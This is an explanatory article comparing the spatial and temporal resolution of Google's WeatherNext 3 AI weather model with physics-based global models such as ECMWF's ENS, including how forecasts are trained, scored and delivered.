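# WeatherNext 3's hourly multi-resolution forecasts compared with physics-based weather models

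## What is a global weather model, and what does its resolution mean?

A global weather model is a computer program that starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state over the whole Earth and calculates how it will change, typically over the next ten to fifteen days. Physics-based models do this by solving equations. AI weather models, which several forecasting centres now run every day, are neural networks that have learned from archives of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. They are faster and cheaper to run than physics-based models and more accurate by many measures, but their output has been coarser in both space and time. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) presents a new AI model from Google and describes its resolution as on par with that of physics-based global models. "Resolution" has at least five senses in forecasting,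 so the significance of that claim depends on which one is meant.

### From observations to a physics-based forecast

The motion of air follows a system of differential equations that nobody can solve exactly. The Republic Hydrometeorological Service of Serbia's *Numerical Weather Prediction* describes how models approximate the solution. They represent the atmosphere by its values at a finite number of points, spaced out horizontally and vertically, and solve the equations approximately for one short time step after another. The wind, temperature, pressure and humidity at each point change according to conditions at the neighbouring points, and the new values are used to calculate the next step. According to lecture slides by Eresmaa (2021), the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the usual standard of comparison in this field, then covered the globe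 with about 6.3 million grid points and moved forward 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast took 1,920 steps.

A weather model can't directly represent anything smaller than the gap between its grid points. A cumulus cloud a kilometre wide is too small for the grid, yet clouds like it carry heat and moisture upwards and change the weather around them. ECMWF uses formulas to estimate the combined effect of such processes on temperature, moisture and wind, a method called parametrisation. One advantage of a finer grid is that the model's equations can calculate some of these processes directly instead of relying on these formulas.

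The calculation also needs a starting state, and measurements alone cannot supply it. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes around 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from satellites, which measure radiation, so forecasters have to infer temperature and humidity. Coverage is uneven and every instrument has errors. The forecasting centre therefore begins with a first guess, which is its previous forecast for the present hour. In an example from the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all*, a forecast starting at 12 UTC (universal time) takes the six-hour forecast made at 06 UTC and corrects it with observations from 12 UTC.

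The size of the correction depends on how much the first guess and the measurement can each be trusted. Suppose the first guess for a town is 10 °C and a thermometer there reads 12 °C. If both have the same typical error, the best estimate is 11 °C. If the guess's typical error is half the thermometer's, the guess gets four times the weight, because weights are proportional to the inverse square of the error, and the estimate drops to 10.4 °C. Even an accurate thermometer can be a poor guide to the temperature of a grid box many kilometres wide, and that mismatch also counts as observation error. Real systems weigh millions of values together, and a measurement of one quantity can correct another. For example, a measured fall in pressure at one place also changes the estimated wind.

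Meteorologists call this process data assimilation and its result the analysis. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes the centre's method, 4D-Var, which repeatedly adjusts the starting point of a short forecast until the forecast agrees more closely with observations across both space and a period of time. The adjustments are consistent with physical laws, so the analysis is a state the atmosphere could plausibly be in. Global centres typically produce a new analysis every six hours.

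A centre can also run the same procedure over decades of old observations with one fixed, modern system. The result is called a reanalysis, and the best known is ECMWF's ERA5. Reanalyses usually have a lower resolution than current forecasts, according to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* (2020) on reanalysis. This lower resolution matters because AI models learn from reanalyses.

### How an AI model learns the same step

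An AI weather model learns to forecast from an archive of past weather and contains no equations of motion. To train one, developers take two states from the archive, say midnight and 06:00 on some day in 1994, and have the network predict the state at 12:00. They measure the difference between the prediction and the archived 12:00 state, then adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce it. After hundreds of thousands of rounds covering decades of weather, the network can forecast six hours ahead in a single pass. A physics-based model with 450-second steps needs 48 steps to cover the same period. For longer forecasts, the program feeds the output back in as input, so a fifteen-day forecast takes sixty passes.

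ECMWF runs a model of this kind, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. It trained the single-forecast version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, then fine-tuned it on operational analyses from 2016 to 2023. Each day's run takes minutes, but it still starts from the analysis that the physics-based system produces. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AI forecast models mostly depend on ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses for both training and forecasting. Errors in these data therefore carry over into the forecasts. If the analysis is too warm over a mountain range, a model trained only on that analysis will forecast too warm there as well.

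Google DeepMind and Google Research released WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) describes output on three grids. The grid spacing is 5 km for near-surface temperature and dewpoint (the temperature to which air must cool before its moisture condenses), 10 km for other surface quantities such as wind, rain and cloud cover, and 25 km for the upper atmosphere. Surface forecasts advance in one-hour steps, and most upper-air quantities in six-hour steps. The main runs reach fifteen days ahead. Besides analyses, the model takes in satellite images directly, and part of it was trained on weather station readings.

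### Five meanings of resolution

Those distances refer to horizontal grid spacing, the distance between neighbouring points on the map, which is what most people mean by resolution. Modellers usually state it in degrees. A quarter of a degree is about 27 km at the equator, which people round to 25. The east–west distance shrinks towards the poles, where the meridians converge, and is half as long at the latitude of Oslo as at the equator. A finer grid quickly increases the computation needed, because a global grid has about one million points at 0.25°, 6.5 million at 0.1° and 26 million at 0.05°.

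A model with fine horizontal resolution can still have coarse vertical resolution. WeatherNext 3 gives upper-air values at 13 pressure levels, which are heights identified by their air pressure. The 850 hPa level lies at roughly 1.5 km and the 500 hPa level at roughly 5.5 km. ECMWF's atmospheric data assimilation uses 137 levels.

A forecast also has a resolution in time, which is the interval between one predicted map and the next. If a model produces maps only for 12:00 and 18:00, they may miss a thunderstorm that starts at 14:00 and clears by 17:00, and even a six-hour rainfall total would not show which hour the downpour came. This interval is different from a physics-based model's internal time step. A model that advances 450 seconds at a time may still publish hourly values.

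A forecast's time step is separate from how often a centre starts a new forecast from fresh data. Each start is called an initialisation, and the lead time is the time from initialisation to the moment being forecast. A forecast with hourly steps can still be out of date, because the data take hours to collect and process. According to Google Research, ECMWF's physics-based forecasts become available 5.75 to 7 hours after their nominal start. Since a new forecast starts only every six hours, a user late in the cycle is reading one whose starting state is about half a day old.

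Effective resolution, the remaining sense, is the size of the smallest weather features that a model represents realistically. It is always coarser than the grid spacing. A wave needs at least two grid points, one for the crest and one for the trough, and a model represents features near that limit badly. Researchers can measure effective resolution by calculating how much of the wind's energy belongs to motions of each size. In the real atmosphere, this energy follows a known curve from large motions to small ones. A model matches the curve down to a certain size, then falls below it because its numerical methods remove energy from the smallest motions. *Evaluating mesoscale NWP models using kinetic energy spectra* defines effective resolution as the size at which the model falls below the curve, usually several grid spacings.

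### Why the grid changes the temperature

Air generally cools with height, so a model's temperature for a town depends on the height at which the model places the ground. In an imaginary alpine valley whose floor lies at 400 m, a 25 km grid box would include the ridges on both sides, and its average height might be 1,200 m. A 5 km box mostly on the valley floor might average 500 m. ECMWF's standard correction assumes that temperature falls by 5.5 °C per kilometre of height, which would make the coarse box 4.4 °C colder than the valley floor and the fine box about half a degree colder.

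Model terrain can differ noticeably from real terrain even on grids much finer than 25 km. In its guidance for forecasters, ECMWF gives the example of Vevey, a Swiss town on Lake Geneva at 412 m. On a grid of about 9 km, the grid point used for the town had a model height of 693 m. This 281 m difference requires a temperature correction of about 1.5 °C. Narrow valleys may be missing from the model's terrain altogether.

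The height correction takes little computation and often works, but it relies on air getting colder with height, as it usually does. On a still winter night, cold air drains downhill and collects on the valley floor, leaving it colder than the slopes above. The correction then makes the valley forecast worse because it raises the temperature at lower elevations. When Rasp and colleagues compared forecasts with weather station measurements, they applied a height correction to the temperatures from the 25 km and 10 km grids, and it improved the coarser forecasts most. It made almost no difference for the 5 km forecasts. We would expect this pattern if errors in ground height account for a good part of a coarse grid's error.

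A height correction cannot fix the errors that a coarse grid causes near coasts. Ventnor lies on the southern shore of the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, and Newport lies inland. In ECMWF's example, both towns take their forecast from the same grid point, which the model treats as entirely land. ECMWF warns that the forecast for Ventnor may not show the sea's effect at all. For Bembridge, on the island's eastern tip, none of the four surrounding grid points counts as land, so its forecast comes from a sea point. The island measures roughly 40 km by 25 km. A 25 km grid would put a point or two on it, and a 5 km grid would put a dozen or more, enough to distinguish the shore from the interior. The finer spacing alone does not guarantee that the extra values are accurate.

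### Ensembles, and how to score them

No analysis is perfect, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors at the start grow into large ones. Forecasting centres therefore make a set of forecasts for the same period, called an ensemble, in which each forecast is a member. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on ensembles, the centre's physics-based ensemble, ENS, consists of one control forecast made from the best available data and 50 others with slight changes to the starting state and to the model. Google's paper and many older documents call the control forecast HRES, a name ECMWF dropped in May 2026, according to its *Forecaster User Guide*. WeatherNext 3 produces 64 members by injecting random noise into its network.

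Each member is meant to be equally likely, so if 16 of the 64 show rain at three o'clock, the forecast chance of rain is 25%. The more the members differ, the harder the weather is to predict that day and the less confident forecasters can be.

Scoring an ensemble is harder than scoring a single forecast, because the spread matters as well as the middle. The usual measure, and the main one in Google's paper, is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

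CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the value that occurred, X and X′ are two members drawn independently at random, and E is the average over all such draws. The first term is the average distance between a member and y. The second term, which is subtracted, is half the average distance between two members. A lower score is better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast, which is degrees for temperature.

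Suppose an ensemble's three members predict 14, 16 and 18 °C and the thermometer shows 17 °C. Their errors are 3, 1 and 1 °C, an average of 1.67 °C. Three members make nine ordered pairs, counting each member paired with itself, and the differences within the pairs add up to 16 °C, an average of 1.78 °C. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference, or 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C. Other ensembles would have scored as follows for the same 17 °C.

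| Members (°C) | Average distance to 17 °C | Half the average distance between members | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 17, 18 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 14, 16, 18 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 16, 16, 16 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10, 16, 22 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

Three members at 16 °C are closer to the truth on average than 14, 16 and 18, yet they score worse because their range doesn't include the 17 °C that occurred. Scattering the members widely doesn't earn a good score either, as the last row shows. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and CRPS equals the size of the error, so forecasters can use it to compare a single forecast with an ensemble.

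This formula slightly penalizes small ensembles. A variant, the fair CRPS, removes the penalty by leaving out the pairs in which a member is compared with itself. With three members the score changes a lot (from 0.78 to 0.33), but with about fifty it hardly changes. Rasp and colleagues used the ordinary version for WeatherNext 3 and the fair one for the 10 km ENS forecasts, of which they had downloaded only 48 members. Both versions are calculated for one quantity at one place and time and then averaged, so they do not measure whether the values at neighbouring points form a realistic weather map.

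## How large was the resolution gap before WeatherNext 3, and why did it exist?

Rasp and colleagues begin with the premise that leading AI weather models have "lower spatial and temporal resolution than the best physics-based models". This was true of the most widely used AI models when WeatherNext 3 came out in September 2026. Those models gave one value every 25 to 31 km and, in most cases, one map every six hours. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble gave one value every 9 km and, for the first few days, one map every hour. The premise is less accurate for AI models in general, because a few already had finer spatial resolution or hourly forecasts.

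### What the physics-based models offered

Google's paper uses ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, as its benchmark. All 51 members run on a grid of about 9 km with 137 levels, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, and ECMWF starts a new set four times a day. Forecasts that start at 00 and 12 UTC run for 15 days, and those that start at 06 and 18 UTC run for six. ECMWF publishes hourly values for the first 90 hours, three-hourly values up to hour 144, and six-hourly values after that, according to its *Form of Output*.

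ECMWF upgraded its physics-based model to Cycle 50r1 on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The new version has a new ocean and sea-ice model and handles heavy showers differently, but Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, report no change in horizontal or vertical resolution. HRES was originally a separate high-resolution forecast. In the previous version, ECMWF made it identical to the ensemble's control forecast, so the centre was running the same forecast twice until this upgrade (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*).

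On 27 June 2023, ECMWF refined the ENS grid from about 18 km to 9 km. *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* (Lang, Schepers and Rodwell, 2023) describes this upgrade, which brought the ensemble to the grid HRES already used. Until then, an AI model at 25 km was not much coarser than the leading physics-based ensemble. The upgrade opened much of the gap between ensembles because AI developers kept their existing grids.

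The American model, the Global Forecast System (GFS), ran on a 13 km grid, which was coarser than that of ENS. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade* (2026) proposed a move to 9 km in October 2026, a month after WeatherNext 3's release. Thomas (2025), in *Overview of GFSv17*, lists four runs a day to sixteen days ahead, with output every hour for the first 120 hours and every three hours after that, which is more frequent than ENS output. Thomas's slides also show that the new version would calculate on the 9 km grid but write its main output files on the 13 km one, an example of how users of a physics-based model may not receive the resolution at which it runs.

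Other national models had similar grids. In 2025 Germany's ICON ran at about 13 km with 120 levels, and the UK Met Office's global model at about 10 km with 70 levels. The exception was India, whose government launched the Bharat Forecast System in May 2025 with a grid of about 6 km, half the spacing of its predecessor. Officials said it had the finest grid of any global forecasting model in operation.

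Rasp and colleagues use "best" to mean most accurate, not finest. They call ENS the gold standard in physics-based ensemble prediction and claim to match its grid, which they round to 0.1°. The Indian model has a finer grid, which a 10 km AI forecast would not match. ENS is still a sensible choice for the comparison, because it takes more computation to run. ESiWACE, a European project on computing for weather and climate models, counts 6.6 million columns of air in ECMWF's 9 km grid and 26.3 million in a 4 km one. A finer grid usually needs shorter time steps as well, so the computation for a forecast rises roughly with the cube of the refinement. By that rule, one forecast at 6 km takes about as much computation as three and a half at 9 km, and ENS makes 51 forecasts at 9 km.

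Physics-based centres also use coarser grids when they need many forecasts or long ones. ECMWF runs its forecasts for up to 46 days ahead with 100 members on a 36 km grid (ECMWF, 2025), coarser than that of any AI model discussed here. The system that prepares the starting state for GFS uses 80 members at about 25 km. The gap Google set out to close was therefore specific to the best forecasts for the next two weeks.

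### The gap in numbers

ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, and Google's previous model, WeatherNext 2, are the fairest AI models to compare with ENS and GFS, since both were in daily use in the summer of 2026. The second version of AIFS ENS has a grid of about 31 km and 14 pressure levels, and ECMWF publishes its forecasts in six-hour steps.

| | ENS | GFS | AIFS ENS v2 | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
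| Method | Physics-based | Physics-based | AI | AI |
| Grid spacing | 9 km | 13 km | 31 km | 25 km |
| Levels | 137 | 127 | 14 | 13 |
| Output interval | 1 h to hour 90, 3 h to hour 144, then 6 h | 1 h to hour 120, then 3 h | 6 h | 6 h, with a second network for the hours between |
| New forecasts per day | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

ENS calculates every upper-air quantity on 137 levels in each of 6.6 million columns, or about 904 million points. WeatherNext 2 uses 13 levels in each of the 1.04 million columns of its 0.25° grid, or 13.5 million points. At any one moment, ENS has 67 times as many values for a quantity such as temperature. Its finer horizontal grid accounts for a factor of 6.4 and its additional levels for a factor of 10.5.

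The gap in time resolution was smaller and ended after hour 144. AIFS ENS published a map every six hours throughout the 15-day forecast. ENS published one every hour for the first 90 hours, every three hours up to hour 144, and every six hours after that. The centres started new forecasts equally often.

A factor of 67 overstates what users were missing. A physics-based model needs thin layers to calculate how heat and moisture move between them, but most forecast users look only at the surface and a handful of heights. The most important loss for them was horizontal detail near the ground.

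### Three generations on one grid

Google's models became more accurate with each generation, but their horizontal resolution did not improve. GraphCast, published in 2023, made a single forecast on a 0.25° grid in six-hour steps, with 37 pressure levels. GenCast, an ensemble model, followed at the end of 2024 with the same grid but only 13 levels and twelve-hour steps. It produced each step by refining random noise into a weather map over many passes through the network, so short steps would have taken a lot of computation.

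WeatherNext 2, released in November 2025, needs only one pass per step and went back to six-hour steps. Google's *WeatherNext 2* advertised forecasts "8x faster and with resolution up to 1-hour". Less than a year later, Google contrasted the same model with its successor by describing it as working in six-hour increments. Both descriptions have a basis, because the main network predicted every sixth hour and, as Rasp and colleagues explain, a separate network of the same design filled in the hours between. That second network worked from maps six hours apart, so it had little evidence of a storm that formed and died between two of them. Even so, Google already had hourly AI output before WeatherNext 3.

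### Why the grids stayed at 25 km

The horizontal grid is coarse mainly because of the training data. Nearly all these models learned from ERA5, a reanalysis with a native grid spacing of about 31 km, which developers usually download at 0.25°. Interpolating it to 10 km would only blend neighbouring points, so a network trained on the result would learn nothing about a valley or headland between them.

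ECMWF's operational analyses are finer than its ERA5 reanalysis, but there are far fewer of them. The centre moved HRES to its 9 km grid in March 2016, and Google's 0.1° training data start in the same year. ERA5 describes the atmosphere every hour, so the 57 years that Google used, 1959 to 2015, provide about 500,000 hourly states. Operational analyses come every six hours, so the eight years from 2016 to 2023 provide fewer than 12,000. Google filled the hours between analyses with short ECMWF forecasts, which raises the number to about 70,000, but the data still cover only eight Indian monsoons and eight Atlantic hurricane seasons. A network needs many seasons in its training data to learn the unusual ones.

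The operational archive is also inconsistent, because each upgrade of the physics-based model changes the data. Polichtchouk and colleagues found that Cycle 50r1 produces about 1% more precipitation than the previous version, with a shift towards light rain, and slightly lower temperatures over tropical land. A network trained on a decade of analyses learns a mixture of the behaviour of several model versions, but must start its forecasts from the newest one. Because of this, Google's researchers trained the production version of WeatherNext 3 on experimental 50r1 data from January 2026, almost four months before ECMWF made the switch. Reanalyses avoid this problem, and ERA6, ECMWF's successor to ERA5, will have a grid of about 14 km, which should provide long, consistent records closer to the resolution of ENS.

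Developers also had little to gain from finer grids by the usual measures of success. WeatherBench 2, a widely used benchmark for AI weather models, calculates its headline scores on a 1.5° grid, where neighbouring points are about 165 km apart at the equator. A model's forecasts can improve greatly around a fjord or an island without changing those scores.

### Why memory limited both the grid and the levels

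Even with better data, a finer grid is hard to fit in the memory of the chips that train neural networks. These networks turn the weather at each grid point into a list of numbers and do their calculations on the lists. In WeatherNext 3, each list has 1,024 entries. If each entry takes two bytes, storing one list for every point takes 2.1 GB on a 0.25° grid and 13.3 GB on a 0.1° grid.

Training multiplies the memory needed, because the program normally keeps each layer's intermediate results so that it can work backwards from the forecast error and find which of the network's internal numbers to adjust. Google's method also compares two ensemble members at a time. A single set of lists for two members at 0.1° would take 26.6 GB, and a TPUv4, one of the chip types Google used to train WeatherNext 3, has 32 GB of memory. Developers can recalculate some results instead of storing them, but this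 adds computation. They can also divide the globe among several chips, as Google did, but passing data between the chips takes time.

Google reduced the computation needed for training by starting on coarse grids. The network trained for 500,000 steps on a 1° grid, which has about a hundredth as many points as a 0.1° grid. It then trained for 32,000 steps at 0.25° before cyclone training, and for only 8,000 in its first stage at 0.1°. Coarse maps are enough for learning how highs, lows and fronts move, so the developers could leave the 0.1° grid until the end.

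The shortage of levels must have a different cause from the coarse horizontal grid, because ERA5 has 137 levels, as many as ENS. The most likely explanation is computing capacity. WeatherNext 3 has six upper-air quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, which makes 78 numbers per grid point at 13 levels and would make 822 at 137. Because the network takes two successive states as input, it would have to compress 1,644 upper-air numbers into a list of 1,024 before adding anything about the surface. Leaving out most of the levels saved capacity with little loss, because neighbouring levels usually have similar values and a network that doesn't solve equations between layers has less need for closely spaced ones.

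### Why six-hour steps were safer than hourly ones

ERA5 is hourly, so a lack of data doesn't explain the six-hour steps either. Shorter steps require more passes, and errors build up from one pass to the next. A fifteen-day forecast takes 60 passes with six-hour steps and 360 with one-hour steps. If a network made the air 0.01 °C too warm on each pass, the forecast would be 0.6 °C too warm after 60 passes and 3.6 °C too warm after 360.

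An hour's change is easier to predict than six hours' change, so the error per pass should be smaller. But to break even in this example, the error would have to shrink to a sixth, and some errors do not depend on the length of the step. For instance, a network may blur the weather map slightly each time it converts the map to its internal lists and back, whether the step is one hour or six. Errors can also grow faster than simple addition suggests, because a blurred map looks unlike the analyses the network trained on and the network may handle it worse.

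Huawei's developers worked around this in Pangu-Weather, published in 2023, by training four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and using the longest steps that would fit. A forecast for 56 hours ahead takes two 24-hour steps, one 6-hour step and two 1-hour steps, which is five passes instead of 56. This gives hourly forecasts with little accumulated error. But neighbouring hours come from different chains of networks. Hour 23 takes six passes and hour 24 takes one, so the forecast can jump between them in a way the real atmosphere wouldn't.

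Another remedy is to train a network on chains of its own forecasts, so that it learns to correct for its own errors. Google trained WeatherNext 3 on chains of up to eight passes. Eight passes cover two days with six-hour steps, long enough for a storm to develop, but only eight hours with one-hour steps. Longer chains take more computation and, unless the program recalculates intermediate results, more memory. The constraint that kept grids coarse therefore also favoured long time steps.

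Physics-based models have to advance a few minutes at a time whatever the output interval, because their approximate solutions become inaccurate or unstable if the steps are too long. ECMWF already calculates the state of the atmosphere every 450 seconds, so producing hourly maps requires little extra beyond the capacity to store and send them. To produce hourly output, a neural network needed either many more passes or a way to predict several hours in a single pass.

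### AI models that were already finer or hourly

Microsoft's Aurora, the clearest exception to the gap in horizontal resolution, had closed most of that gap for a few quantities but none of the gap in time. Microsoft's researchers presented it in 2024 and published it in *Nature* in 2025, and one version forecasts on a 0.1° grid. Because fine data was scarce, they first trained the network on a large and varied collection of coarser weather and climate data, then adapted it to ECMWF's 0.1° analyses. Aurora's upper-air values are also on the 0.1° grid, which is finer than WeatherNext 3's grid for those values. But the 0.1° version advanced six hours at a time and made a single forecast instead of an ensemble. It gave temperature, wind and pressure at the surface and left out rain and cloud.

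WindBorne Systems is an American company that flies weather balloons and builds AI models. Its *What's New in WeatherMesh-6* describes a global model that stays at 0.25° but starts a new forecast every hour. WindBorne uses AI to produce its own starting states from eleven types of observation, including satellite measurements and readings from its balloons, so it doesn't have to wait for a physics-based analysis. Its midnight forecast is ready within 30 to 40 minutes, hours before ECMWF's.

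Hourly updates improved WindBorne's forecasts. In forecasts three days ahead of wind 100 m above the ground, its first forecast of each six-hour cycle was 7.4% more accurate than AIFS ENS, and its last was 11.4% more accurate. The comparison used the average of each ensemble's members from January to March 2026. A model can therefore gain accuracy from fresher data without any change to its grid, so WeatherNext 3's hourly refresh and finer grid are separate advances.

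WindBorne also has a 3 km model, finer than any global model mentioned so far. The company trained it on high-resolution analyses over the United States and Europe, and it forecasts 72 hours ahead and refreshes every 15 minutes. WindBorne Systems found it more accurate for temperature and wind over the United States than HRRR, the 3 km regional model that American forecasters use, at every hour after the start. The company says the model also works outside the regions where it was trained, but the published accuracy figures cover only the contiguous United States. This is strong evidence that neural networks can handle fine grids where fine training data exist, but it does not show that the same detail would be accurate over the Andes or central Africa, where the network had no such data.

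The AIFS forecasts gained an hourly option shortly before WeatherNext 3 came out. In July 2026 Ingstad, Clare and colleagues described Hourglass, a network that takes maps several hours apart and produces maps for the hours between them. It resembles the second network in WeatherNext 2, but it can work with both global and regional forecasts and is probabilistic, so it can generate several plausible versions of the missing hours. Rasp and colleagues mention Hourglass in their paper but did not compare it with WeatherNext 3, because Hourglass forecasts were not yet readily available.

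By the summer of 2026, developers had built AI models with a 0.1° grid, hourly maps or hourly starts, but none of the models above combined a global 0.1° ensemble with native hourly steps and a full set of surface quantities, including rain, cloud and sunshine. A wind-farm operator who wanted all of that from one global ensemble for at least the first 90 hours of the forecast still had to use ENS.

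### Who was first with hourly forecasts?

Google DeepMind's product page calls WeatherNext 3 "the first global weather model that generates forecasts every hour of the day". But WindBorne contradicted this in its June 2026 description of WeatherMesh-6, about three months before Google's release, by stating that its global model produces a new forecast every hour. Rasp and colleagues cite the description as an example of research into AI-based data assimilation.

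In the WeatherNext 3 paper, Google's researchers write that the model starts a forecast every hour instead of every six, "as is typical for most global weather models", and do not claim to be first. Google DeepMind's product page does make that claim, without mentioning grid spacing, and it is wrong. A claim limited to finer grids might hold up, since WindBorne's hourly global forecasts are on a 25 km grid and Google's surface forecasts are on grids of 10 km or finer.

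## What does WeatherNext 3 provide at 5, 10 and 25 km?

At each six-hour mark, every member of a main WeatherNext 3 forecast has 100 maps, with two at 5 km, 20 at 10 km and 78 at 25 km. This count is based on the variable list in Google's model guide and excludes two maps of wind speed, which Google calculates from other maps.

The main runs start at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC and reach 15 days ahead. The other 20 runs of the day, which Google calls interim runs, stop after 48 hours and contain only the surface variables.

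| Grid | Variables | Time step | Runs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | Temperature and dewpoint at 2 m, learned from weather stations | 1 h | 24 |
| 10 km | Temperature and dewpoint at 2 m, learned from analyses | 1 h | 24 |
| 10 km | Wind at 10 m and 100 m | 1 h | 24 |
| 10 km | Sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature | 1 h | 24 |
| 10 km | Total, high, medium and low cloud cover | 1 h | 24 |
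| 10 km | Total and direct solar radiation at the ground | 1 h | 24 |
| 10 km | Precipitation, in three versions | 1 h | 24 |
| 10 km | Six-hour totals of precipitation and of both kinds of radiation | 6 h | 4 |
| 25 km | Temperature, humidity, geopotential, two wind components and vertical velocity on 13 pressure levels | 6 h | 4 |

### Two versions of temperature and humidity

Users get two forecasts of temperature and dewpoint for every place and hour. The 5 km version comes from the station head, the part of the network that Google trained on weather-station readings. Google releases these values on a global grid of about 26 million points, so a village without a weather station also has a forecast, although Google's guide describes the values as being "at station locations". The 10 km version comes from a separate output stage, and the two can disagree. The 5 km version is better suited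 to finding the temperature at one address, and the 10 km version to combining temperature with wind or cloud, because it shares their grid and training data.

Google's announcement promises "moisture" at 5 km, and its product page promises humidity. The variable that users receive is dewpoint, from which they can calculate relative humidity, as Rasp and colleagues did for their evaluation. The formula is

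RH = 100% × e(T_d) / e(T)

Here T is the temperature, T_d is the dewpoint and e is the vapour pressure at which air of a given temperature is saturated. At 20 °C with a dewpoint of 10 °C, the two pressures are about 23.3 and 12.3 hPa, so the relative humidity is 53%. An error in either variable causes an error in the humidity. For example, if the temperature forecast is one degree too high and the dewpoint is right, the calculated humidity drops to 49%.

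### Wind, sunshine and rain at 10 km

WeatherNext 3 forecasts wind at 10 m, the standard height for weather stations, and at 100 m, roughly the height of a wind turbine's hub. The network predicts an eastward and a northward component, and Google calculates the speed from them for each ensemble member. Users who have only ensemble averages need this speed. If half the members predict a 10 m/s wind from the west and half predict 10 m/s from the east, the average components are zero, which suggests calm air, even though the average speed is 10 m/s.

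The two radiation variables are the total sunlight reaching the ground and the part that arrives directly from the sun. The difference between them is the diffuse light scattered by air and cloud. The distinction is useful for solar farms because mirrors that concentrate sunlight work only with the direct part. The values are energy totals for each hour, so 1.8 million joules per square metre corresponds to an average of 500 watts per square metre.

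The three precipitation variables are separate estimates of the same precipitation. The network learned one from ECMWF's data and another from IMERG, a satellite-based NASA product. It learned the third from PARDIG, Google's own estimate of past precipitation, which relies on radar measurements from space. Google labels the PARDIG version "experimental" in its variable list, but Rasp and colleagues report that PARDIG matches ground radar and rain gauges more closely than IMERG does. They say they included IMERG because it is popular. Users who choose the IMERG version because it lacks the "experimental" label may therefore get less accurate forecasts.

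### The upper atmosphere at 25 km

The 78 upper-air maps show six quantities on each of 13 pressure levels, from 1000 hPa near the ground to 50 hPa at a height of about 20 km. One of the six quantities is geopotential, which users divide by 9.80665 to get the height of a pressure level. Forecasters use maps of these heights to locate the large highs and lows that steer the weather.

This part of the forecast uses the same grid as WeatherNext 2 and mostly the same six-hour steps. However, Rasp and colleagues trained the network to predict six of the 78 maps hourly: temperature and geopotential at 300 and 500 hPa, and the two wind components at 1000 hPa. Google's variable list has no separate entries for these hourly maps.

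### When the forecasts arrive

According to Google's release schedule, a main run is available 7 hours and 45 minutes after its nominal start, and an interim run after 7 hours and 10 minutes. Runs usually arrive within 15 minutes of these times. Both delays are slightly longer than the seven hours that Rasp and colleagues assumed when they measured the benefit of hourly updates.

According to ECMWF's 2020 product catalogue, *Atmospheric model Ensemble 15-day forecast*, the first day of an ENS forecast is available 6 hours and 40 minutes after the nominal start, and the fifteenth day an hour later. ENS is slightly ahead when both models start at the same time, but WeatherNext 3 gains an advantage from its additional runs in between. At 17:30 UTC, the newest available ENS forecast is from the 06:00 run, and the newest WeatherNext 3 forecast is from the 10:00 run. The difference in the age of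 the data is more than four hours, because WeatherNext 3 also uses satellite images taken after its nominal start. The 10:00 run covers only two days and has no upper-air maps, so for next week's weather or the wind at cruising altitude, the newest WeatherNext 3 forecast is also from the 06:00 run.

The data available to users also depend on which service they use. Google Cloud Storage has all 64 ensemble members and the upper-air maps. Google's *WeatherNext forecasts on Earth Engine* describes a simpler version for a map-analysis service, with the ensemble mean and the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles for each surface variable at each point and hour.

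These summaries are much smaller but leave out information. If the 75th percentile of rainfall is zero and the 90th is above zero, users can tell only that the chance of rain is between about 10% and 25%. The summaries also can't show how likely two events are to happen together. For example, a power grid operator might worry about an hour that is both calm and overcast, when wind and solar output are low. The ensemble members with the least wind may not be those with the most cloud, so the operator needs the full ensemble to estimate how likely such an hour is.

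### How many values the finer grid adds

The 0.1° grid has 1,801 rows of 3,600 points from pole to pole, or 6,483,600 points. The 0.25° grid has 721 rows of 1,440 points, or 1,038,240. The 0.1° grid's spacing is 2.5 times finer, so it has 6.2 times as many points.

Hourly steps multiply the difference, because a 15-day forecast then has 360 maps instead of 60. For ENS the total is 144: 90 hourly, 18 three-hourly and 36 six-hourly. ESiWACE's figure for the columns in ECMWF's 9 km grid completes the comparison. The number of values for one surface variable, counting all members, is:

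- WeatherNext 3: 6,483,600 points × 360 maps × 64 members ≈ 149 billion
- WeatherNext 2: 1,038,240 points × 60 maps × 64 members ≈ 4 billion
- ENS: 6,599,680 points × 144 maps × 51 members ≈ 48 billion

WeatherNext 3 produces 37 times as many values as its predecessor and three times as many as ENS. It exceeds ENS mainly because it keeps hourly steps after hour 90, and also because it has more ensemble members. Its horizontal grid has slightly fewer points than that of ENS.

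At four bytes per value, 149 billion values take up about 600 gigabytes. This fits Google's warning to users of its Cloud Storage files that a 64-member global forecast contains "hundreds of gigabytes", if it refers to a single variable. A complete main run has about 4.1 trillion values, or more than 16 terabytes before compression. The two 5 km variables account for 29% of those values, and the 78 upper-air maps account for 8%.

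### Where Google's descriptions disagree

WeatherNext 3 forecasts wind near the ground on a 10 km grid, as Google DeepMind's product page states, and wind on pressure levels on a 25 km grid. Google's announcement gives the resolution of "atmospheric variables, like wind speed" as 25 km, so a wind-farm operator who relied on it would expect a grid 2.5 times coarser than the one available at turbine height.

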